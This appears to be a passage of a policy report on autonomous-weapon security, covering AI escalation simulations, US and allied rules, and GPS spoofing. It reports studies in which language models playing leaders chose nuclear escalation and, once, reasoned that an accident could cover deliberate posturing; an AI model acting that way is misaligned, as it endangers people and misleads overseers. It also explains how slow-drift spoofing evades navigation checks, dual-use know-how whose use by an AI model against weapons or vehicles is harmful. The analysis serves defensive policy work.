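This is decent evidence, but it concerns governments that lose an uncrewed aircraft. It offers little reassurance about a munition that kills another country's sailors, because the government that must then show restraint has lost people rather than equipment. Drones may also make encounters more frequent, even if each one is less dangerous. If shooting down a drone is safer than shooting down a pilot, governments may do it more often, and they may send drones to places where they would never send a pilot.

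### Wargames and simulated crises

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, used a wargame to examine how the speed of autonomous weapons can escalate a conflict. In the game, set in the near future, China faced the United States and its Asian allies, and both sides had many autonomous weapons. The speed of those weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended. Wong and colleagues also judged that machines would be worse than people at recognising an opponent's attempts to calm a crisis. A single game can show that such escalation is conceivable, but not how likely it is. Because the weapons did not exist, their behaviour in the game reflected what the designers and players assumed about them.

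Later studies had language models act as national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of one model govern eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy chose from 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real effects and did not mention a simulation. They tested five models from three starting points (peace, an invasion and a cyber-attack) and ran ten games for each combination. The table gives the averages for games that began in peace.

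| Model | Violent but non-nuclear, share of actions | Nuclear, share of actions | Nuclear actions per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 0 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 without safety training | 5.65% | 7.08% | 20.4 |

Rivera and colleagues describe nuclear use by the ordinary models as rare. That is fair per action, since nuclear attacks made up 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions. But its eight countries took almost 600 actions in a typical game, so that share amounts to more than one nuclear attack per game.

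The paper scores each country's daily actions, from −2 points for a conciliatory step to 60 for a nuclear one. Average scores were higher at the end than at the start in every condition, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5's score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, an increase of 156%. The paper gives the increase as 256%, which is actually the final score as a percentage of the starting one. All five models are long obsolete and their scores differed widely, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest.

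In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

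At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and threats of strategic nuclear strikes occurred in 76%. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side took a nuclear step, even just a signal, the other backed down 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a time limit. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, the median of its highest level per game was 900 in those games and 175 in open-ended ones.

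Payne's game also included accidents that looked deliberate. The program occasionally replaced a player's chosen action with a more violent one, and only that player knew. These accidents caused two of the three cases in which a model reached all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in another, and the program raised both to the top of the scale. In the third case, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. After a different accident, Claude wrote that the opponent's ignorance of it could provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. A real government might reason the same way, which gives a victim another reason to doubt an apology.

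These episodes illustrate how malfunctions can escalate a conflict, but they don't measure how important malfunctions are. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and the three games without one are too few for a useful comparison. By design, accidents could only make an action more violent, whereas many real malfunctions stop a weapon from firing. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

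Simulated crises cannot show how often real ones escalate. The prompts supply the countries, their grievances and the available actions, and a different set of actions might produce different wars. In Rivera and colleagues' simulation, orders take effect immediately, and there are no generals to question them or allies to object. Nobody can die, and fear of death may be much of what has restrained human leaders. The models also play heads of state, a role that Payne notes no one proposes to give them. Neither study therefore tests whether autonomous weapons would act faster than the people in charge could respond.

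The studies are more useful as a warning about AI advisers. GPT-5.2 would have passed a safety test made up only of open-ended games. Payne also cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human experts in a fictional US-China crisis. An officer who asks such a model for options during a real crisis has little reason to assume that its advice will be cautious.

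### Hotlines, incident rules and human control

A hotline lets one government explain a malfunction before the other retaliates. Washington and Moscow opened theirs in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled. A hotline cannot help with an exchange that ends in half a minute, but it can keep leaders from adding to the damage afterwards. It works better if the two sides have agreed in advance what evidence will accompany a call, since neither has much reason to believe a bare denial. One side may also refuse to talk, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart tried to call him after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023.

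Countries can also agree on rules to prevent encounters between their forces from going wrong. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their crews would keep clear of each other's ships, signal their manoeuvres and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles. Their navies met every year to review complaints. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an equivalent for autonomous craft in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Such an agreement would regulate how the craft behave near other countries' forces, not the weapons themselves, which are the subject of the treaty talks at the UN. It might require drone boats to keep a minimum distance, identify their owner and show whether they are under remote control.

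Such rules would reduce the number of triggers in most of the escalation chains and settle basic questions such as a drone's legal status. When a Chinese crew took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea in December 2016, the United States called it a sovereign vessel, while China said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device. China returned the drone five days later.

A captain can interpret a rule, but an autonomous boat needs the rule written into its software, which other navies cannot inspect. Publishing too much of the software is also risky. An opponent who knows that a boat reacts at 500 metres can harass it indefinitely from 510 metres, or send a fishing boat to 490 metres to provoke an incident.

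Human control of nuclear weapons has the widest support of the three remedies. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 19 November 2026, the United States, China and Russia declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. However, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks.

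A rule that people must make the decision to launch would stop software from launching a missile by itself. It would not have removed the danger in 1983, when people were in full control but the warning they received was false. The people deciding also need a second source of warning that does not share the first one's flaws, such as ground radar to check a satellite. This check takes time because radar can detect a missile only after it has risen above the horizon.

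### The US-China channel

The United States and China announced their own hotline on 25 and 26 September 2026, during and after Xi's visit to Washington. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments, they agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, whose next session was due by November. The Chinese text calls the technology AI, while the American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

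The channel was still being set up in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the countries "are establishing" it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the line or what would follow an alert. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November without giving details. No public statement up to the end of that month appears to confirm that the line is open.

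The AI incident channel planned by the US and China may not cover weapons at all. The specialists in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expect it to handle AI agents that break into computer systems, or an accidental cyber-attack that shuts down a hospital. One of them, Paul Triolo, points out that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Another, Melanie Sisson, would send any incident that affects nuclear command quickly to both leaders. This leaves open whether a navy should use the channel when its drone boat fires on a Chinese one.

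Trump and Xi also reached an understanding about military decisions when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the only public account of it is Bessent's. VOA notes that it was in no written statement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it will work. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi asked only that AI remain "under human control".

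*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes Bessent in terms that support two very different rules. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that "no major military operation" should start without a human. Read strictly, the first rule could forbid a ship's gun from firing in automatic mode. The second permits almost every autonomous weapon now in use, including the radar-hunting munition, since a person launches it and a single launch is hardly a major operation. A misfire by that munition would therefore not break the second rule, and it might not activate the hotline either unless the two governments add weapons to the list of incidents that require a call.

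## What the written rules require

Many rules on autonomous weapons are written down, unlike the Trump-Xi understanding. The most detailed public ones are American, starting with Directive 3000.09, which imposes duties as well as defining terms.

### Protection that fits the harm

The level of protection the Department of Defense requires depends on the weapon. Its directive requires safety features, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity that fit the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or of "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". Anti-tamper mechanisms hinder or reveal attempts to extract or change what is inside captured or exported equipment.

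A drone that carries one kilogram of explosive over open sea therefore needs less protection than one that carries 50 kilograms over a city, even if both run the same software. The number of weapons at risk also matters, so a secret key that unlocks 1,000 munitions needs enough protection for all 1,000 warheads. The words about interference extend the rule to attacks that don't make a weapon hit the wrong target. An intruder who stops 500 munitions from launching on the first morning of a war may decide the battle without causing any unintended engagement.

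Ordinary risk assessment multiplies the probability of a failure by the harm it would do. If two weapons suffer random faults equally often, and one could kill 100 people while the other could kill one, the first carries 100 times the risk. But attackers choose their targets, and many would prefer the deadlier weapon. If they are ten times as likely to attack it and just as likely to succeed, it carries 1,000 times the risk of the other weapon. Protection may therefore have to increase faster than the potential harm.

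The principle is hard to apply because engineers build in the protection years before a commander decides where to use the weapon. They can design for the worst use anyone might authorise, which is expensive, or the armed force can restrict where it uses the weapon. The directive supports the second option by requiring commanders to use each weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing and certification.

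### What designers have to build

For cybersecurity, the directive relies on another instruction, 8500.01. Under it, owners give each system separate ratings of low, moderate or high for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The radar-hunting munition would presumably rate high for integrity but might rate lower for confidentiality.

Weapons that use AI must also be resilient "in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing". An adversarial attack often relies on an adversarial example, an input altered to make a trained model produce a wrong output. A pattern painted on a truck, for instance, might lead the model to classify the truck as a radar. The directive gives no figure for resilience, so a programme manager cannot learn from it whether misclassifying one painted truck in 50 is acceptable. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible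 for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

A weapon must also complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain more input from an operator before continuing. If an enemy jams the radar-hunting munition's radio, it cannot get operator input, so it must end any attack it cannot finish within its area and time limits.

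These limits work only if the munition has the correct ones stored and measures its position accurately, so moving the stored box or sending a false navigation signal defeats them. Fuel is a cruder limit, but nobody can change it by radio. With 40 minutes of fuel at 120 km/h, the munition can fly at most about 80 km.

### Two reviews and a waiver

An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before forces receive it, the same panel must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The first review checks that the design minimises failures and their consequences. The second checks that the programme has put the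 safety, anti-tamper and cyber measures in place, and that someone is monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the reviews, and some systems fall outside the directive altogether.

| System | Directive applies? | Two senior reviews? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing anti-ship missile | Yes | No | The crew selects the ship, so the missile is semi-autonomous |
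| Ship's close-in gun | Yes | No | A sailor supervises it, and it defends a crewed ship against missiles |
| Radar-hunting munition | Yes | Yes | It goes looking for targets, with or without a radio link |
| Fusion platform | No | No | It is unarmed and not a weapon system |
| Software that attacks networks | No | No | The directive excludes cyber capabilities |

The missile and the gun are exempt from the reviews but not from the security duties. The department must also record why it considers a weapon exempt, before development and again before fielding.

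A modified weapon needs fresh reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the panel approved. This is a good rule, but it covers only weapons that have been modified. If an enemy invents a new kind of decoy and the owner leaves the munition unchanged, the rule doesn't require a review, and routine monitoring has to catch the problem.

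In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not define urgent need. With a waiver, the weapon must still resist spoofing, but no senior panel has to confirm that it does.

The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 now requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days of granting a waiver. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last, according to the summary in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* adds that an earlier act requires a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

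### What the directive leaves out

The exclusion of cyber capabilities covers only autonomous software for operations in computer networks, not the cybersecurity of weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 text, said that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the text.

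The rules' exclusion of unarmed platforms, and with them targeting software, is more troubling. During the war with Iran, American forces struck a girls' school they had labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The strike killed an estimated 120 children, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report reprinted by NDTV. Nobody has publicly established whether AI played a part in the error, but even perfect security in the weapon itself would not have prevented the strike.

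Other rules cover part of this gap. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) governs cybersecurity for national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence and command systems, and requires protection at least equal to that of other federal systems. The fusion platform must therefore keep intruders out, but the directive's requirement to resist deceptive inputs, which can arrive without an intruder, still does not apply to it.

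### How MIL-STD-882E sets the level of rigour

For system safety, the directive refers to MIL-STD-882E, a 2012 Department of Defense standard. Engineers using the standard rate hardware risks by combining the severity of a possible accident with its probability. This does not work for software, because software does not wear out and past failures in one program are little help in predicting failures in another. For software, the standard replaces probability with how much control the software has over something dangerous.

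Severity has four levels. A catastrophic accident can kill or permanently disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one can cause permanent partial disability or hospitalize at least three people. A marginal one makes someone miss at least a day of work, and anything less is negligible. Severity and control together determine a number from 1, the most demanding, to 5.

| What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
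|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls the hazard, with no chance of safe intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Controls the hazard, with time for an independent safeguard to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Issues commands that something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives people safety-related information | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

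At level 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. Level 2 drops the analysis of code, and level 3 also drops the analysis of design. Level 4 requires only safety testing, and level 5 requires no safety work.

The radar hunter's mistakes can kill people, so it belongs in the catastrophic column. Without a radio link, its software chooses a target and dives, and nobody can stop it, which puts it in the top row and at level 1. A link that gives the operator time to abort moves it down one row but keeps it at level 1. Keeping the same level is helpful because an enemy can jam the link, which puts the weapon back in the top row.

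The fusion platform only informs people, so it belongs in the third or fourth row, at level 2 or 3. The programme therefore does not have to analyse the code, because a human approves the nominations. This makes sense only if the approver would notice a wrong nomination.

The directive and MIL-STD-882E use "autonomous" differently. The standard uses "autonomous" for the top row of its software control table and "semi-autonomous" for the second. A radar-hunting weapon with a working abort link is autonomous under the directive, but its targeting software may be semi-autonomous under the standard.

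A programme can skip some of its level 1 work and still comply with the standard if it records a high risk and a senior acquisition official formally accepts that risk. This leaves a record of who accepted the risk, which is useful after an accident, but it does not make the weapon harder to deceive.

The standard also protects less well against enemies than against accidents. Its levels set how thoroughly engineers must check a system but don't specify which attacks to check for, so a team could finish all the level 1 work without ever testing a painted truck. Reading code reveals little about a trained model, because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers that no programmer wrote.

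### NSPM-11 and the missing update

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, has four pillars. Adoption means removing barriers to rapid deployment. Adaptation means drawing on commercial and open-source AI from varied suppliers. Assurance means that AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that suppliers must not be able to disable it. Accountability means that commanders remain responsible for the lawful use of AI, which may not be used for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

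Critics concentrate on the first pillar. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, from EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, argues that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights. But the memorandum is stricter than existing policy in one respect on robustness. The Pentagon's AI principles call for testing within a system's defined uses, while the White House defines robustness to include performance in conditions the system was not intended to operate in, which enemies will try to create. The memorandum also orders a joint strategy with baseline AI security practices within 120 days.

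The update to Directive 3000.09 was due on 3 September, 90 days after the memorandum. As of 4 December, the department does not appear to have published one. It may be late, or it may have finished a version without publishing it, as it did in April with its new doctrine on choosing targets, which Bloomberg uncovered. In that case, the defence committees should know, because a law from fiscal 2024 gives the secretary 30 days to notify them of any change to the directive and explain it. Lateness seems the simpler explanation, but no public evidence confirms either one.

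Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, warns of a potentially radical change in the American approach. Horowitz told NOTUS he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want weapons that work.

The current edition of the directive, from 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and provides for approving weapons that attack without further human action. A Pentagon official's statement to NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" is therefore misleading. Because the directive has no rule that a person must approve each strike, a new edition could allow more autonomy in practice without removing such a rule.

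### The argument over speed

Hegseth argues for speed most clearly in a memo on counter-drone weapons that he signed on 28 September. He told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the main changes are that lawyers should finish weapon reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, officials may grant interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so some details may have changed.

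Faster approval matters because a base that waits six months for it has no new defence against drones in the meantime, and nobody counts the resulting deaths as failures of the review. Speed can also improve security, because a weapon that spends three years in review arrives with defences against the attacks of three years ago. According to NDTV, the April targeting doctrine goes further and suggests that the pace of future war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

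Under the memo, services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This is a problem because an enemy who learns to fool the weapon's sensors creates a new risk without changing the weapon. The department should state explicitly that this counts as a material change.

Opponents of haste can also point out that the people who check weapons are already short of staff. In October, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of them said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The division that teaches these tenets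 had authority to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026.

Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request is more worrying. It would cut funding for the Pentagon's operational test office by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). That office sets testing standards for autonomous weapons and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them.

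The number of weapons to check is likely to grow. Hegseth's staff want a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, with a mission to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers, according to Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

No public data show whether weapons that went through shortened reviews fail more often than others. The case for shortened reviews seems strongest for a short-range weapon that defends one base and that its crew can test every week. It is much weaker for a wide-ranging, single-use weapon like the radar hunter.

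### Britain and NATO

The British counterpart is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Its main advantage over the American directive is that it covers the ministry's AI in general, so a British fusion platform would fall under the same policy as a British munition. But it would not cover a weapon that runs on fixed rules without AI, however autonomous.

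Under JSP 936, teams must assess a system's risks throughout its life, and more senior people must approve riskier projects. This resembles the American principle of matching protection to consequences, but the British policy applies it to a project's approval as well as its engineering. Each major defence organisation must also have a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. Like the directive, JSP 936 appears to set no numerical standard for resisting deception.

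NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. The reliability principle calls for testing the safety, security and robustness of AI within well-defined uses, in wording very similar to the Pentagon's. The principles are political commitments, and NATO does not approve its members' weapons. NATO's publication AOP-52 is closer to MIL-STD-882E because it covers the safety of software in munitions, but it is guidance too. Allies can therefore bring munitions with very different protection to the same battle, where one country's poorly protected weapon can hit another's troops.

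### The talks in Geneva

The only worldwide text on autonomous weapons that mentions hacking is a set of 11 guiding principles. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, adopted them in 2019. One principle lists "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing" among the safeguards that states should consider when they develop or acquire autonomous weapons, but a state that considers a safeguard and rejects it as too expensive still complies.

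In 2023, the convention's group of experts agreed that states should, where necessary, limit an autonomous weapon's targets and the duration, area and scale of its operation. A 2025 working draft kept these limits and added self-destruct and self-deactivation mechanisms where appropriate. According to A News, the experts reached consensus on the elements of a possible instrument before the November 2026 review conference, but did not decide whether it should be legally binding.

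The conference did not decide either. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that it ended on 21 November with a two-year mandate for the experts to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people.

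Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. The UN General Assembly does not require consensus, and 163 states had voted to call for negotiations in one of its committees a few weeks earlier. Supporters could take the issue there, but if the main producers of autonomous weapons refused to join the treaty, the security of those weapons would be left to national policy.

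### Which rules bind

A word such as "must" in a rule reveals little about who can set the rule aside.

| Rule | Legal force | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war on distinguishing civilians and taking precautions | Binds states and their forces | No commander or minister |
| Legal review of new weapons | Treaty duty for Britain; Pentagon policy in the United States | For the United States, the Pentagon |
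| Notifying Congress of waivers and changes to the directive | US law | Congress |
| Directive's security duties | Pentagon policy | The secretary of defense, by changing the directive |
| Directive's two senior reviews | Pentagon policy | The deputy secretary, for urgent need |
| MIL-STD-882E | Binds a contractor if the contract includes it | Officials who tailor the contract or accept the risk |
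| NSPM-11 | Presidential order to agencies; outsiders cannot enforce it in court | The president |
| JSP 936 | British defence policy | The Ministry of Defence |
| NATO and CCW principles | Political commitments | Each government |

Congress may turn some of the policy into law. Liang reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would write the directive's review process into statute. It would also require fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, records of how a weapon selected its targets and a central store of data on failures and near misses. The House version largely defers to the Pentagon. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), Congress had not passed a final bill by mid-November, and Democrats were about to take control of both chambers.

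The law of war contains no cybersecurity standard, but it can require some security. It prohibits attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. If a commander knows that enemy spoofing regularly diverts radar-hunting weapons into a nearby town, he cannot treat the next one as precise because it passed its tests. He may have to use another weapon, move the search area or call off the attack, even if the deputy secretary has waived every review.

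## Protecting sensors and navigation from deception

Spoofing is one of several ways to deceive a weapon from outside. The table compares how five of them affect the radar-hunting munition's information about the world.

| Method | What the enemy does | Effect on the munition's picture |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drowns out satellite signals with noise | Its position becomes less and less certain |
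| Spoofing | Broadcasts false satellite signals | Its position is wrong but looks normal |
| Decoy | Sets up a cheap transmitter that imitates a radar | A target appears where there is none |
| Camouflage | Covers the radar with netting that matches the ground | A real target is missing |
| Adversarial example | Paints a special pattern on the radar truck | The camera captures the truck, but the model misses or mislabels it |

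Software can usually detect jamming because the signal disappears, and it can then switch to another source. Spoofing may leave no such sign. A decoy can cause an error even when every measurement is accurate, because there is a transmitter at the measured location but it is mistaken for a radar.

Camouflage works on both people and machines, while an adversarial pattern may defeat a model but look garish to a person. Researchers are starting to combine the two. *VFACamou* (2026) presents a method for designing clothing meant to fool both a drone's detector and a person watching the video.

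### How a false signal moves a receiver

A navigation satellite continually broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get a distance. Three distances would be enough if the receiver had a perfect clock. Its cheap clock is off by an unknown amount, so it needs a fourth satellite, and for each one it solves the same equation:

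*measured distance = true distance + speed of light × clock error*

A satellite navigation receiver uses signals from four satellites to solve for its three position coordinates and its clock error. The signals travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so changing a signal's arrival time by one microsecond changes the measured distance to that satellite by about 300 metres.

A spoofer sends imitation satellite navigation signals, shifting the timing of each by a different amount. The receiver then calculates correctly but gets a position the spoofer chose. Shifting every signal equally would change only the receiver's clock error. Genuine signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. Civilian signals follow a published format that anyone can copy, whereas military ones use secret codes.

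A University of Texas team spoofed the GPS signals of a flying drone on 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security. According to *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012), the 10-pound drone was hovering about 18 metres above the desert at White Sands Missile Range, using civilian GPS. From a hilltop 620 metres away, the team sent signals that made the drone appear to be rising, so its autopilot descended. A safety pilot stood by to keep it from going out of control. University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* calls the test the first known unequivocal demonstration that spoofing can commandeer a drone.

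The team controlled the drone only briefly and roughly. They could easily have made it crash, but to steer it precisely they would have needed to know its true position constantly and have a good model of its autopilot. The test also provides little evidence about a weapon with a military receiver.

The drone took its height from an altimeter and ignored the height that GPS reported, but its software still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height. False GPS signals could therefore still force it down. Other designs with several sensors could have the same weakness.

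### Jamming in Ukraine

Most of the combat evidence concerns jamming. According to confidential Ukrainian assessments of American guided weapons, which The Washington Post obtained in 2024, more than half of GPS-guided Excalibur shells hit their targets in early 2023, but fewer than 10% did some months later. Kyiv Post relays similar figures from The New York Times, based on nearly 3,000 shells, in which the hit rate fell from 55% in January 2023 to 6% in August.

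The later figures are uncertain because crews were firing far fewer shells by then and many impacts went unobserved, but a fall that large is hard to explain by missing records alone. Ukrainian gunners had largely stopped using the shell before the United States stopped sending it, although they also complained that it took too long to program.

Other weapons held up better, according to the Post:

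| Weapon | Reported performance |
|---|---|
| JDAM, a guidance kit for bombs | Misses of 20 metres to 1.2 km within weeks of its debut; over 60% hits for much of 2023 |
| Rockets from HIMARS launchers | Sometimes 15 metres or more off target |
| GBU-39, a small glide bomb | Nearly 90% hits |
| Storm Shadow, a British cruise missile | Less susceptible; it also uses two other navigation systems, including a terrain map |

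A rocket that misses a pontoon bridge by 15 metres and lands in the water leaves the bridge undamaged. The assessments attribute the GBU-39's results to its small size, but that better explains why it is hard to shoot down than why it resists jamming.

These numbers mostly describe 2023, not current hit rates. The Belfer Center's *Navigating Without GPS* (2026) still relies on the same Ukrainian assessments for its claim that jamming degrades these weapons. How quickly each side adapts may be a better guide to the future than any single percentage. JDAM's makers delivered an improved version in May 2023, but the fix lasted only about two months, as Russia responded and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July.

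### A check that catches jumps but misses drifts

Many guided weapons also carry inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and add them up to estimate movement. They need no outside signal that an attacker could jam or spoof, but their errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² shifts the position estimate by ½ × 0.01 × *t*², which is 18 metres after one minute and 29 kilometres after 40 minutes. A navigation filter therefore keeps correcting the inertial estimate with satellite fixes.

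The filter can also use the inertial estimate to check each new fix. Suppose the difference between the two normally has a standard deviation of 15 metres, and the munition compares them once a second for 40 minutes, or 2,400 times. A limit of three standard deviations, 45 metres, would produce six or seven false alarms per flight. A limit of five, 75 metres, would produce about one every 700 flights, so the designer chooses 75 metres. If a spoofer suddenly moves the position by 120 metres, or eight standard deviations, the software rejects the fix.

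A patient spoofer instead moves the false position by one metre per second. If the filter closes a tenth of the gap between its estimate and each accepted fix, the gap grows until a tenth of it equals one metre. It therefore settles at 10 metres, well inside the normal range.

| False signal | Gap between fix and estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump of 120 m | 120 m | Rejected at once |
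| Drift of 5 m per second | Settles near 50 m | Random noise usually pushes it over the limit within a minute |
| Drift of 1 m per second | Settles near 10 m | About a 2% chance of an alarm in 40 minutes; the munition ends up 2.4 km off course |

By the end of the flight, the munition could be searching more than two kilometres outside the area its operator approved, even though every check had passed.

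A better test would average the gap over many seconds, which would reveal a steady gap of 10 metres. But an inertial sensor whose error grows by one metre per second produces exactly the same gap, so software that treats it as an attack will raise false alarms over ordinary sensor drift.

In June 2013, Bhatti and Humphreys spoofed the GPS of a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean with the captain's cooperation, as they describe in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*. They made the yacht's reported position drift sideways at half a metre per second, which looked like the effect of an ocean current. The captain kept correcting towards the planned line on his screen, which took the yacht off its real course. When they later ran their own detector on the recorded data, it missed the drift until the yacht was 200 metres off course. When they raised the drift to two metres per second,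 the detector caught the attack in time in four out of five runs, each of which started its checks at a different moment.

Checks for spoofing can miss an attack if they are so frequent that no single change looks unusual, or so rare that the attack succeeds between them. For a ship with 200 metres of safe water on each side, the worst attack still had about a 90% chance of success with the best interval between checks. In a separate calculation, a margin of seven kilometres reduced the risk almost to zero. A commander who expects spoofing can likewise leave a wide margin between a weapon's search box and the nearest town.

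Detectors have since improved. In *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing in Reinforcement Learning Based UAV*, Panda and Guo (2025) detect spoofing by watching for sudden changes in a trained model's estimate of how well a flight is going. Their method beat conventional detectors in their experiments. But *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) still describes slow spoofing as a hard problem, partly because there are few examples to train detectors on and small drones have little computing power.

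### A position the satellites cannot influence

The consistency check fails because satellite fixes keep correcting the position estimate used to check them. The same false signals would also mislead a second satellite receiver. A reliable check needs a position estimate that has never depended on satellite signals and whose error does not keep growing.

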